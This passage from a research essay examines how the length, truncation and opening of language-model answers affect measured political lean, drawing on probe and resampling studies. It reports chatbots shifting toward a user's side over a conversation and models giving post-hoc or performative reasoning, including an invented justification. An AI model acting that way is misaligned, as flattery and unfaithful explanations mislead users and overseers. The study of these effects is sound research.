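| GPT-4o | 0.345 | 0.220 | 0.316 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 0.301 | 0.089 | 0.225 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.181 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.294 | 0.341 |
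| Kimi K3 | 0.312 | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.317 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.314 | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.265 |

Every tilt in the table is above the baseline, although Grok's economic tilts are so close to it that the difference could be random variation between runs. Under coverage, all eight models again leaned libertarian and left. Seven had economic tilts 0.075 to 0.181 above the baseline. Grok's was 0.015, which is 0.048 below the baseline and almost exactly balanced.

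A shared direction in these results does not show that length has no effect on a model's lean, because the paper gives no tilt for any single length. The coverage and priority tilts pool answers with limits of 50 to 200 words, and the elaboration tilts pool answers with limits of 150, 200 and 1,000 words and answers with no limit. A model whose tilt was 0.50 at 50 words and 0.10 at 200 could have the same pooled tilt as one that stayed at 0.30 throughout.

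Comparing the two measures doesn't show whether longer answers lean differently either. The average economic tilt rises from 0.18 under priority to 0.31 under elaboration, while the social tilt falls from 0.30 to 0.23. Models may lean further left on economics when they have more room, or the two measures may treat the same text differently. The published figures can't separate these explanations because the response length and the measure change together.

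The ranking of the models also changes somewhat. The rank correlation between priority and elaboration, calculated from the table, is 0.55 on the social axis and 0.71 on the economic one. Gemini has the largest social tilt under priority but only the fifth largest under elaboration. Coverage and priority agree better, at 0.76 and 0.81, but this is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest because both measures come from the same verdicts on the same short answers.

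The researchers say they have released their responses and annotations, which would be enough to calculate a tilt at each length. Anyone calculating it would have to choose between a share and a net count. The paper's coverage tilt is a net count divided by the number of key points on the list, not the number in the answer, so it would be the same for both rent-control answers above, even though the left share falls from 67% to 55%.

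### What models add when they write more

Longer answers cover more arguments. Claude asserted 31% of the key points on average in answers of up to 100 words, and 57% in answers of 700 to 1,000 words. Each topic had about nine key points, so this is an increase from just under three to about five. Most of the additional words therefore develop arguments, introduce points outside the list or serve another purpose, such as giving a recommendation. The average key point took up six words (about 12% of the answer) at the 50-word limit and about 35 words (4%) at the 1,000-word limit.

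Models that write equally long answers cover a similar number of arguments. At the 1,000-word limit, Claude's coverage was 8.7 percentage points higher than Grok's, but Claude wrote 881 words on average and Grok wrote 280. The researchers attribute most of the gap to length. Comparing two chatbots under the same word limit can therefore make the one that writes more look more thorough, even when the other would have covered as much at the same length.

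The study also recorded which argument came first in answers with no word limit or a limit of at least 150 words. On average, 62.5% of answers to social questions opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of answers to economic questions opened with a left-wing one. Models sometimes open with an argument and then reject it. They dismissed 9.6% of authoritarian openings but only 2.0% of libertarian ones, and 5.4% of right-wing openings compared with 2.4% of left-wing ones. Excluding the dismissed openings raises the libertarian share to about 64%.

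The economic result may arise because models tend to begin with the case for whatever is proposed. Each question asks about a proposal, and on six of the nine economic topics the proposal is the left-wing side. Three of the six are subsidies, for journalism, space exploration and vocational education. A model that always began with the case for the proposal would open on the left in 67% of economic answers, more than the 57.3% in the study. On the social axis, the same model would open on the libertarian side in only 53% of answers, because the proposal is the libertarian side on ten of 19 topics, so this tendency alone can't explain the social result. The choice of proposals could also have inflated the economic tilts under the other measures, if models say more in favour of a proposal than against it.

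### Limiting the words and cutting the text

How researchers obtain a short answer affects which arguments it contains. A model told its word limit can select what to leave out, so the salience study treats the arguments that remain at 50 words as the essential ones for that model. Only 13% to 22% of the key points appeared consistently at every limit from 50 to 200 words. An answer written to a word limit is therefore evidence of a model's priorities, but its balance of arguments may differ from that of a longer answer.

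A word limit can also work as a target. At the 1,000-word limit, every model wrote between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much as it did with no limit. Claude's average rose from 422 words to 881. A researcher who sets a high limit to avoid constraining the model may therefore get answers about twice as long as users see. Short limits cause a different problem, because models stop short of them by different amounts. At the 200-word limit, Grok averaged 107 words, not many more than Claude's 94 at the 100-word limit. Comparing answers by their actual length avoids both problems.

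When a hidden token limit cuts an answer short, the score depends on the order of the arguments. Suppose the 400-word answer on rent control gives its six left-wing arguments before its five right-wing ones. A cut after 100 words might leave only the first three arguments, all left-wing, for a left share of 100%. If the model alternated between sides, the cut would distort the score much less.

### Keeping only the first line

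Some researchers shorten answers after the model has generated them. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of GPT-2, one on 4.8 million tweets by Republican users and the other on the same number by Democratic users. They wanted to see whether the copies would reproduce each party's opinions of 30 people and groups. For each prompt, such as "Joe Biden is the", each copy generated 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens. If a continuation had several sentences, the researchers kept only its first line. A sentiment classifier then scored the remaining text as −1, 0 or +1, and the researchers used the average score as the community's stance.

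They adopted the rule because several sentences may contain mixed sentiments, which makes the overall sentiment hard to identify. But mixed sentiment can be the correct result. If a model wrote that a politician is the best speaker in the party and added on the next line that nobody should believe what the politician says, the rule would keep the praise and delete the warning. The rule makes classification easier by removing qualifications that a study of long answers would need to measure.

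The rule did little visible harm in that study. With the best prompt, the trained models matched a survey of American voters on which party was more favourable in 97% of cases. The models only had to rank the two parties correctly, so an error that affected both copies equally would cancel out. The training data consisted of tweets, which rarely develop an argument over several paragraphs. In a check on the best prompt, roughly two thirds of the generated texts were already in the training data.

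Text can also be too short to contain a stance. When the prompt was only a name, the models often produced a few question marks or a mention of another user, and accuracy fell to 85%.

The rule suits chatbot answers less well because they often begin with background. An answer that opens "Rent control is a policy that limits how much landlords can charge" and then argues against it for 300 words would count as neutral. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* found that, depending on the model, 12% to 23% of words organised the answer in this way or described a position without evaluating it. If the first line instead begins "Critics warn that rent control reduces building, but", a simple classifier could score the objection that the model is about to reject.

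### Asking for the answer alone

The remaining method is to request a short answer, for example by telling the model to give its choice and nothing else. Models do not always comply. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often this happens on questions in mathematics, logic and language. They compared two ways of getting a direct answer:

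- For a requested answer, the prompt told the model to give only the final answer, without any working.
- For a forced answer, the researchers also prefilled the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of the requested answers on two mathematics tests and 32% on a test of logic and language were longer than 16 tokens. On one of the mathematics tests, the rate ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. When a stricter prompt ruled out showing any working "under any circumstances", models still gave long answers a third of the time.

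Many of these long answers contained reasoning. An LLM judge read 2,525 requested answers and looked for a step, such as a calculation, that was not already in the question. At most 1% of the short answers had one, compared with 63% and 68% of the long answers on the two mathematics tests and 44% on the logic test. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as by repeating the question.

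The reasoning changed the results. When models were asked for a direct answer to competition mathematics questions but gave a long one, they were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, they were correct 17.7% of the time when forced to answer at once and 46.9% when told to reason step by step. Many answers that a researcher would have classified as direct were therefore much closer to reasoned ones.

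Ariel and colleagues also ranked models by how much each gained from step-by-step reasoning. When they only requested direct answers, rewording the request reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on one test. When they forced direct answers, the same rewording reversed 1%. A political ranking based on requested one-word answers could be just as sensitive to wording if some models reason before choosing and others do not.

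Ariel and colleagues did not test political questions, so it is uncertain how much this matters for them. Debevc and colleagues' experiments suggest that writing before choosing can shift a model's score on the Political Compass Test. A study that extracts only the final word will treat one model's one-word "agree" as the same kind of evidence as an "agree" that another model gives after writing two paragraphs about rent control.

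The problem may also vary by topic. Models were more likely to write long answers to harder mathematics questions. If they also wrote more about contentious issues, supposedly short answers would mix immediate choices on easy topics with reasoned ones on difficult topics. An apparent difference between topics might then be an effect of length.

A forced answer prevents visible reasoning but, like other prefilled answers, can hide a refusal. Showing the model examples may be a less forceful way to keep replies short. Five solved examples that gave only the answers cut the share of long replies on one mathematics test from 43.7% to 4.0%. In a political test, though, the examples could bias the model's choice, as they can in questionnaire modelling. An easier safeguard is to record the length of every reply before extracting the choice, and to report how many exceeded the requested length.

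That safeguard works only for text the researcher can see. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. The reasoning can be hidden, so a one-word answer about rent control may follow several hundred words that the researcher never reads.

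## Does the opening of a response predict the stance of the whole?

Researchers who cut answers off after 50 or 100 tokens assume that the missing text wouldn't have changed the stance. They could test this by coding the stance of successively longer openings of each answer and comparing those labels with the label for the whole answer. No published study appears to have done this for political answers, so the only evidence is indirect, from research on quizzes, refusals and reasoning. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* found that the first argument was more often libertarian or left-wing, so openings lean the same way as whole answers on average. But the averages can match even if many individual answers end on a different side from where they began.

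### How much the opening settles

Let S be the stance of a finished answer, with +1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposition. If a model answers the same question many times, S varies from run to run, and Var(S) measures how much. For a given opening of t tokens, E[S | first t tokens] is the average stance of all the answers the model might go on to write. The share of the variance that the opening explains is

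Var(E[S | first t tokens]) / Var(S)

The share is 0 if every opening leads to the same average stance, and 1 if each opening always leads to a single stance. First-token scoring of listed options is the extreme case, where t is 1.

Take the model from the earlier rent-control example, which opens with "Rent" 70% of the time, "Yes" 20% and "No" 10%. Suppose its answers end like this:

| First token | Share of answers | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Average stance |
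|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 90% | 10% | 0% | +0.9 |
| No | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% | −0.9 |
| Rent | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |

The variance of all the answers is 0.542 and the variance of the three averages is 0.235, so the first token explains 43% of the variance. Most of that 43% comes from the minority of answers that open with "Yes" or "No". An answer that opens with "Rent" is as likely to end in support as in opposition.

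A longer opening can't explain less. Each new token divides the answers that share an opening into smaller groups, and the averages of those groups still centre on the average of the original group. Dividing a group can therefore spread the averages out but can't pull them together. In symbols,

Var(E[S | first t+1 tokens]) = Var(E[S | first t tokens]) + E[Var(E[S | first t+1 tokens] | first t tokens)]

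and the last term is an average of variances, which is never negative. Suppose half of the "Rent" answers have a second token that leads to an average stance of +0.3, and the other half have one that leads to −0.3. The second token then adds 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063 to the explained variance, and the share rises from 43% to 55%.

The share of Var(S) explained by the text reaches 1 by the end of the answer if the same text always gets the same label. If the judge's labels vary between readings, part of Var(S) is noise from the judge, and the share stays below 1 even with the full answer.

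### Why a judge may do worse

The explained share is the upper limit on how well anyone can predict the stance from the opening. A judge sees only the opening's words, but reaching this limit also requires knowing how the model usually continues from them. For example, "Rent control limits how much a landlord can charge" looks neutral, but if the model goes on to oppose rent control in four out of five answers and support it in the fifth, the best prediction is −0.6.

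If J is the judge's score for the opening, the average squared error of its prediction has two parts:

E[(S − J)²] = E[Var(S | first t tokens)] + E[(E[S | first t tokens] − J)²]

A judge that predicts a response's stance from its opening can be wrong because the opening leaves the stance undecided or because the judge misreads the opening. A longer opening can't increase the first kind of error, but it can increase the second. For example, if an answer begins "Rent control is a mistake" and then spends a paragraph on the case its supporters make, a judge could label the first sentence correctly but label the first 100 words as neutral.

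In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind on quiz questions. They cut off the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at successive points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The second made the model answer at once. The third used a monitor, a separate language model that saw only the text so far.

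On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at about the same pace over the course of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved differed by only 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell less, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on the harder questions.

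Part of the monitor's delay came from its design. Boppana and colleagues let it answer "N/A" until the text pointed to an option, because otherwise it might have solved the question itself. A model that judges political stance would lag for a similar reason if it labeled every cautious opening "neutral". The length of that lag is unknown, because a political stance may develop over several paragraphs, whereas a quiz answer is a single letter.

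### Why each question needs its own calculation

The topic of a question can predict the stance before the model has written anything. For example, a model might support the proposal 90% of the time on half of a test's questions and oppose it 90% of the time on the other half. If support is scored as +1 and opposition as −1, the pooled answers have a variance of 1, and the question alone explains 0.8² = 64% of it. Any opening that mentions the topic would therefore seem to explain at least 64% of the variance, even if nothing else in it indicated the answer's stance.

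The variance within each question is 0.36, which is the part the opening has to explain. Researchers should therefore hold the prompt fixed, find the explained and total variance for each question, sum each across questions, and divide the explained sum by the total sum. Averaging the ratios instead would give a question with almost no variation as much weight as one on which the model is evenly split.

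If a model takes the same side in every run, Var(S) is zero and the ratio is undefined. One complete answer then reveals the stance of all the others, so the opening has no variation to predict. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually picked the same option each time they answered a multiple-choice question. If written answers are equally consistent, reading the opening instead of the whole answer affects only how well the judge can label the text.

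### One hundred openings

These invented counts show how the possible measures differ. In this example, a judge has labeled each of 100 answers to one question twice, once from its opening and once from the full text.

| Label of the opening | Full answer supports | Full answer opposes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Neutral | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Oppose | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

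The two labels match in 45 + 15 = 60 cases, so raw agreement is 60%. Always guessing "support" would also be right in 60 cases. Cohen's kappa is 0.35.

Openings that take a side are much more reliable. Of the 70 that do, 60 (86%) end on the side they started on. Most of the disagreement between openings and full responses comes from the 30 neutral openings, none of which led to a neutral answer.

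The average stance is (50 − 20) / 100 = +0.30 for the openings and (60 − 40) / 100 = +0.20 for the full answers. Estimating the average from the openings would therefore give an error of only 0.10, despite 40 mismatched labels, because many of the errors cancel. The five answers that move from support to opposition offset the five that move the other way. Of the 30 neutral openings, 20 lead to opposition and 10 to support, which lowers the total by 10 points. If all 30 led to opposition, the average would fall from +0.30 to zero.

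Neutral openings are still informative here, since two thirds of them lead to opposition. A researcher who knew this from earlier answers could predict "oppose" after each neutral opening and would be right about 80 answers instead of 60. The average final stance is +0.80 after a supporting opening, −0.33 after a neutral one and −0.50 after an opposing one. Predicting with these averages explains 38% of the variance, compared with 27% when the judge's labels are taken at face value. The full text of the opening can explain at least 38%, and possibly more, because it contains details that the three labels leave out.

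### Predictions made before the answer begins

Several studies have predicted features of a response before the model writes any of it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the end-of-prompt activations of small models (7 or 8 billion parameters). The probes did better than chance at predicting the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining itself.

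In the task closest to political stance, the model discussed a factual statement and then agreed or disagreed with it. The probe predicted whether the model's verdict would be correct, not which side it would take. For two other tasks, Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. The explained share can't drop partway through a response, so the dip in accuracy must come from how well the probes read the activations, not from a loss of information in the text.

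Probes have also predicted refusals. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B reason aloud about a question and then either answer or decline. They set the probe to predict only when its confidence passed a threshold that had given 90% accuracy on validation data. It made predictions on over 15% and 44% of the examples in two sets that included unanswerable questions, and on 83% of a set that included malicious requests. More than 90% of those predictions matched what the model went on to do. The probes did slightly worse when the output was longer (a weak correlation of about −0.06).

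Refusals can be even easier to detect if the model always words them alike. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) sorted about 3,000 chats into refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings and ordinary answers, using only the probabilities of the first token. It compared each chat with the three whose probabilities were most similar. Accuracy ranged from 97.4% for GPT-4o to 99.8% for two reasoning models. But the correct labels were based on the type of prompt, not on what the model wrote. A harmful request would have counted as a refusal even if the model had complied, so the method may partly have learned to recognise harmful requests.

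The probabilities also seem to reflect the response. Some of the ordinary prompts lacked necessary text, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it, and these fell near the refusals, as expected if the model was about to explain that it couldn't help. A blunt political refusal might be just as easy to detect. An answer that sets out both sides of rent control and declines to choose would be harder to detect, because it may open like any other explanation.

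*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) contains the most relevant result for stance. The researchers asked five models with up to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no questions and told them to reason before answering. They applied a probe to the activations just before the reasoning began and scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

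| Type of question | AUC before reasoning, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe almost perfectly predicted judgements of social acceptability, which are more like political opinions than logic puzzles are. When Cox and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, the answer often reversed and the reasoning changed to fit it. In one case, a model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A political argument could likewise be a justification for a stance already encoded in the model's activations.

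However, the reasoning text can still influence an answer that the probe predicts early. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on the anachronism questions with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. These were among the questions on which the probe had been most accurate.

None of these probes measures the explained share, because a model's state at the end of the prompt and its first-token probabilities are identical in every run of that prompt. Neither can distinguish a run that will end in support from one that will end in opposition, so neither explains any of the variance within a question. An AUC near 1 means the question almost fully determines the answer, which leaves little variance for an opening to explain.

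If political stances work like the social judgements, a model will usually take the same side each time it answers a given prompt. But a new prompt produces a new state, so the result doesn't imply that a model asked to agree or disagree will take the same side as it would when writing a blog post.

### Openings that differ by one token

When the outcome varies between runs, a single token may decide it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5's answers. At each position in an answer, they tried the likely alternative tokens, had the model finish the answer many times, and recorded how the mix of final answers changed from one position to the next.

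In the opening example, a model is asked who the British head of state is. It answers Queen Elizabeth if its reasoning includes the year 2021, and King Charles if it includes 2024. In a trivia example, the correct answer stayed the most likely until the 34th token, when the model switched almost entirely to a wrong one. Some of the decisive tokens were punctuation marks or words such as "that" and "who". In a political answer, "Rent control is popular, but" and "Rent control is popular, and" might lead to opposite stances, although a judge would label the two openings the same way.

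The first token can also affect what a model writes much later in a response. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three small reasoning models on mathematics problems. The models usually began their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and the first two led to much longer reasoning. When the researchers replaced "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" and kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, the smallest model went on to write another 419 tokens on average, compared with 1,461 after the original word. Its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit had not simply broken the reasoning.

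That experiment measured length, and nobody has shown that a neutral first word changes a political stance. It might do so indirectly, because longer answers have room for more arguments. The experiment is stronger evidence that a judge who predicts from the meaning of an opening can miss differences in what follows. The two openings differed only in whether they began with "Okay" or "To", which have no political content, and the other 199 tokens were identical, yet the continuations differed greatly in length.

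### Partisan directions inside a model

A probe could track the political content of an answer as the model writes it. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found that models' activations represent political perspectives linearly, with similar perspectives closer together. Slides by Kim and colleagues include an example answer on immigration that first mentions fresh perspectives and economic benefits, then worries about crime. The full sentence is mixed, but it would look favourable to immigration if it were cut off after the benefits.

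*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. When prompted to name the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its activations separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945. Accuracy and AUC are different scales, and tweets with no political content lower the accuracy more than the AUC. Still, the activations seem to contain more partisan information than the model's answers do.

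Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 sentences. After "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for comprehensive and more equitable insurance, and a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The effect was less clear in other examples, such as "Repealing Obamacare would", where pushes in both directions produced arguments against repeal. Removing the partisan component left some completions with a clear slant, which suggests that one direction captures only part of the model's political leaning.

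The direction can therefore influence what the model writes next, but Tam tested its accuracy on politicians' tweets, not on the model's own answers. A score read at the 50th token might describe only the sentence in progress. If an answer opens with the conservative case to rebut it, the probe could score the text as conservative just before the model argues the opposite. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the score at each point with the final stance across many answers to the same question.

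### Five turns of conversation

The closest thing to step-by-step coding of stance comes from conversations. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user talking to a chatbot for five turns in Brazilian Portuguese. The 38 topics included abortion, a wealth tax and the shape of the Earth. Some simulated users pressed for the chatbot's opinion, and others argued a case without asking for one. For 300 conversations, a judge labelled each chatbot reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing.

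Of the 289 conversations with a valid label at all five turns, 31.5% kept the same label throughout. The most common changes were from neutral to agreement (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63). In 44.0% of the conversations where the user had a side, the chatbot's label didn't match that side at the start but did at the end.

The judge's errors explain some of the changes, but probably not most of them. When Nogueira and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions, the judge gave the final reply the same label 92% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally common at every turn, they would make about one sequence in five appear to change even if the chatbot's stance stayed the same. More than two thirds of the sequences showed a change.

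These figures can't tell us how stable a stance is within a single response. Between turns, the user sends a new message, often with a fresh argument or a demand to pick a side, so each reply answers a different prompt. No new message arrives partway through a single response, so its stance is probably steadier. The pattern of the changes may still apply, however. A neutral first reply was a poor predictor of the last one, even with users who favoured neither side. When these users asked directly for an opinion, the chatbots had taken a side by the fourth turn in 96% of cases.

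### A decisive test

The missing experiment is feasible with existing methods, at least on open-weight models, because a researcher can supply the start of an answer and let the model continue. It would go like this:

1. Choose 20 political questions, including some on which the model's stance varies between runs.
2. Collect 40 complete answers to each with ordinary settings and no length limit, and cut each one at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens.
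3. Have a judge code every opening without seeing the rest, and have people code a sample at each length.
4. From each opening, let the model write 25 new continuations, and code the resulting complete answers.

The average stance of the 25 answers estimates E[S | first t tokens] for that opening. The variance of these averages across the 40 openings, divided by the variance of all the answers, estimates the explained share for one question at one length. However, each average contains sampling error, which makes the openings look more different than they are. With K continuations from each opening,

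Variance of the observed averages = Var(E[S | first t tokens]) + E[Var(S | first t tokens)] / K

Suppose the two variances on the right are 0.10 and 0.50, so the true share is 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%. With five continuations, the observed averages have a variance of 0.20 and the share appears to be 33%. With 25, it appears to be 20%. The researcher can estimate the error term from the spread of the continuations and subtract it.

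The design needs 20 × 40 × 5 × 25 = 100,000 continuations. At 400 tokens each, that is 40 million tokens, not counting those used to judge them. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, generated 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 multiple-choice questions on two small models, because they resampled at every token or every sentence. They confirmed that halving the error takes four times as many continuations. They also reduced the number of samples needed by pooling results from neighbouring positions, except across sudden changes. With five to 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling reduced the error about as much as taking three to five times as many samples would.

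Widely spaced cuts would show how much of the stance is determined by the first 50 or 100 tokens, but not where the stance changes. In *Forking Fast*, the error near sudden changes more than doubled, from 0.067 to 0.159, when the researchers resampled every 16 tokens instead of every four. To find the point of change, a study could start with wide spacing and then resample more closely between the two lengths with the largest rise in explained share.

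Resampling would also distinguish between two reasons a judge's labels for the opening and the whole response might disagree. If 24 of the 25 continuations oppose rent control and the judge labelled the opening neutral, the opening strongly predicted the stance and the judge missed it. Calibrating the labels, as in the table of 100 answers, could then recover much of the information. If the continuations split 13 to 12, no judge could have reliably predicted the stance from the opening, and the judge would need to read more of the response.

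### When reasoning comes first

When a model reasons out of sight before it answers, "early" can refer to two different points. If the reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, the 50th visible token is the 2,050th that the model has generated. Let r be the hidden reasoning. The researcher can then ask how much the visible opening explains by itself, or how much it explains together with the reasoning:

Var(E[S | first t visible tokens]) / Var(S)

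Var(E[S | r, first t visible tokens]) / Var(S)

The second share is at least as large as the first, because adding the reasoning, like lengthening the opening, can't reduce how much is explained. It can be much larger. Suppose a model's reasoning favours rent control in some runs and opposes it in others, the answer always follows the reasoning, and every visible answer opens with the same definition. The opening alone then explains none of the variation in stance, and the opening and reasoning together explain all of it. The stance is fixed before the visible answer begins, but a judge who reads only its first word can't tell what the stance is.

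Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal when its stance became fixed either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. The answer often formed in a model's activations at a different point from where the text stated it. Most often, the model kept reasoning after its answer had formed.

Hidden reasoning also complicates the resampling test. If the researcher keeps the original reasoning and resamples only the visible text, the test measures only what the reasoning left undecided, which may be very little. Removing the reasoning changes the condition being tested. Kainan and Zychlinski gave reasoning models an empty block in place of their reasoning, so their 99.8% accuracy applies to models that had skipped it. A commercial service that hides the reasoning may not let a researcher resume from it.

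In that case the researcher can collect many complete answers to each question and train a classifier to predict the final stance from the visible opening. The classifier's accuracy on new answers to the same question is a lower bound on how well the opening predicts the stance, because a better classifier might be more accurate. The model generates new reasoning for each answer, as it would for a user, so the result describes the first of the two shares.
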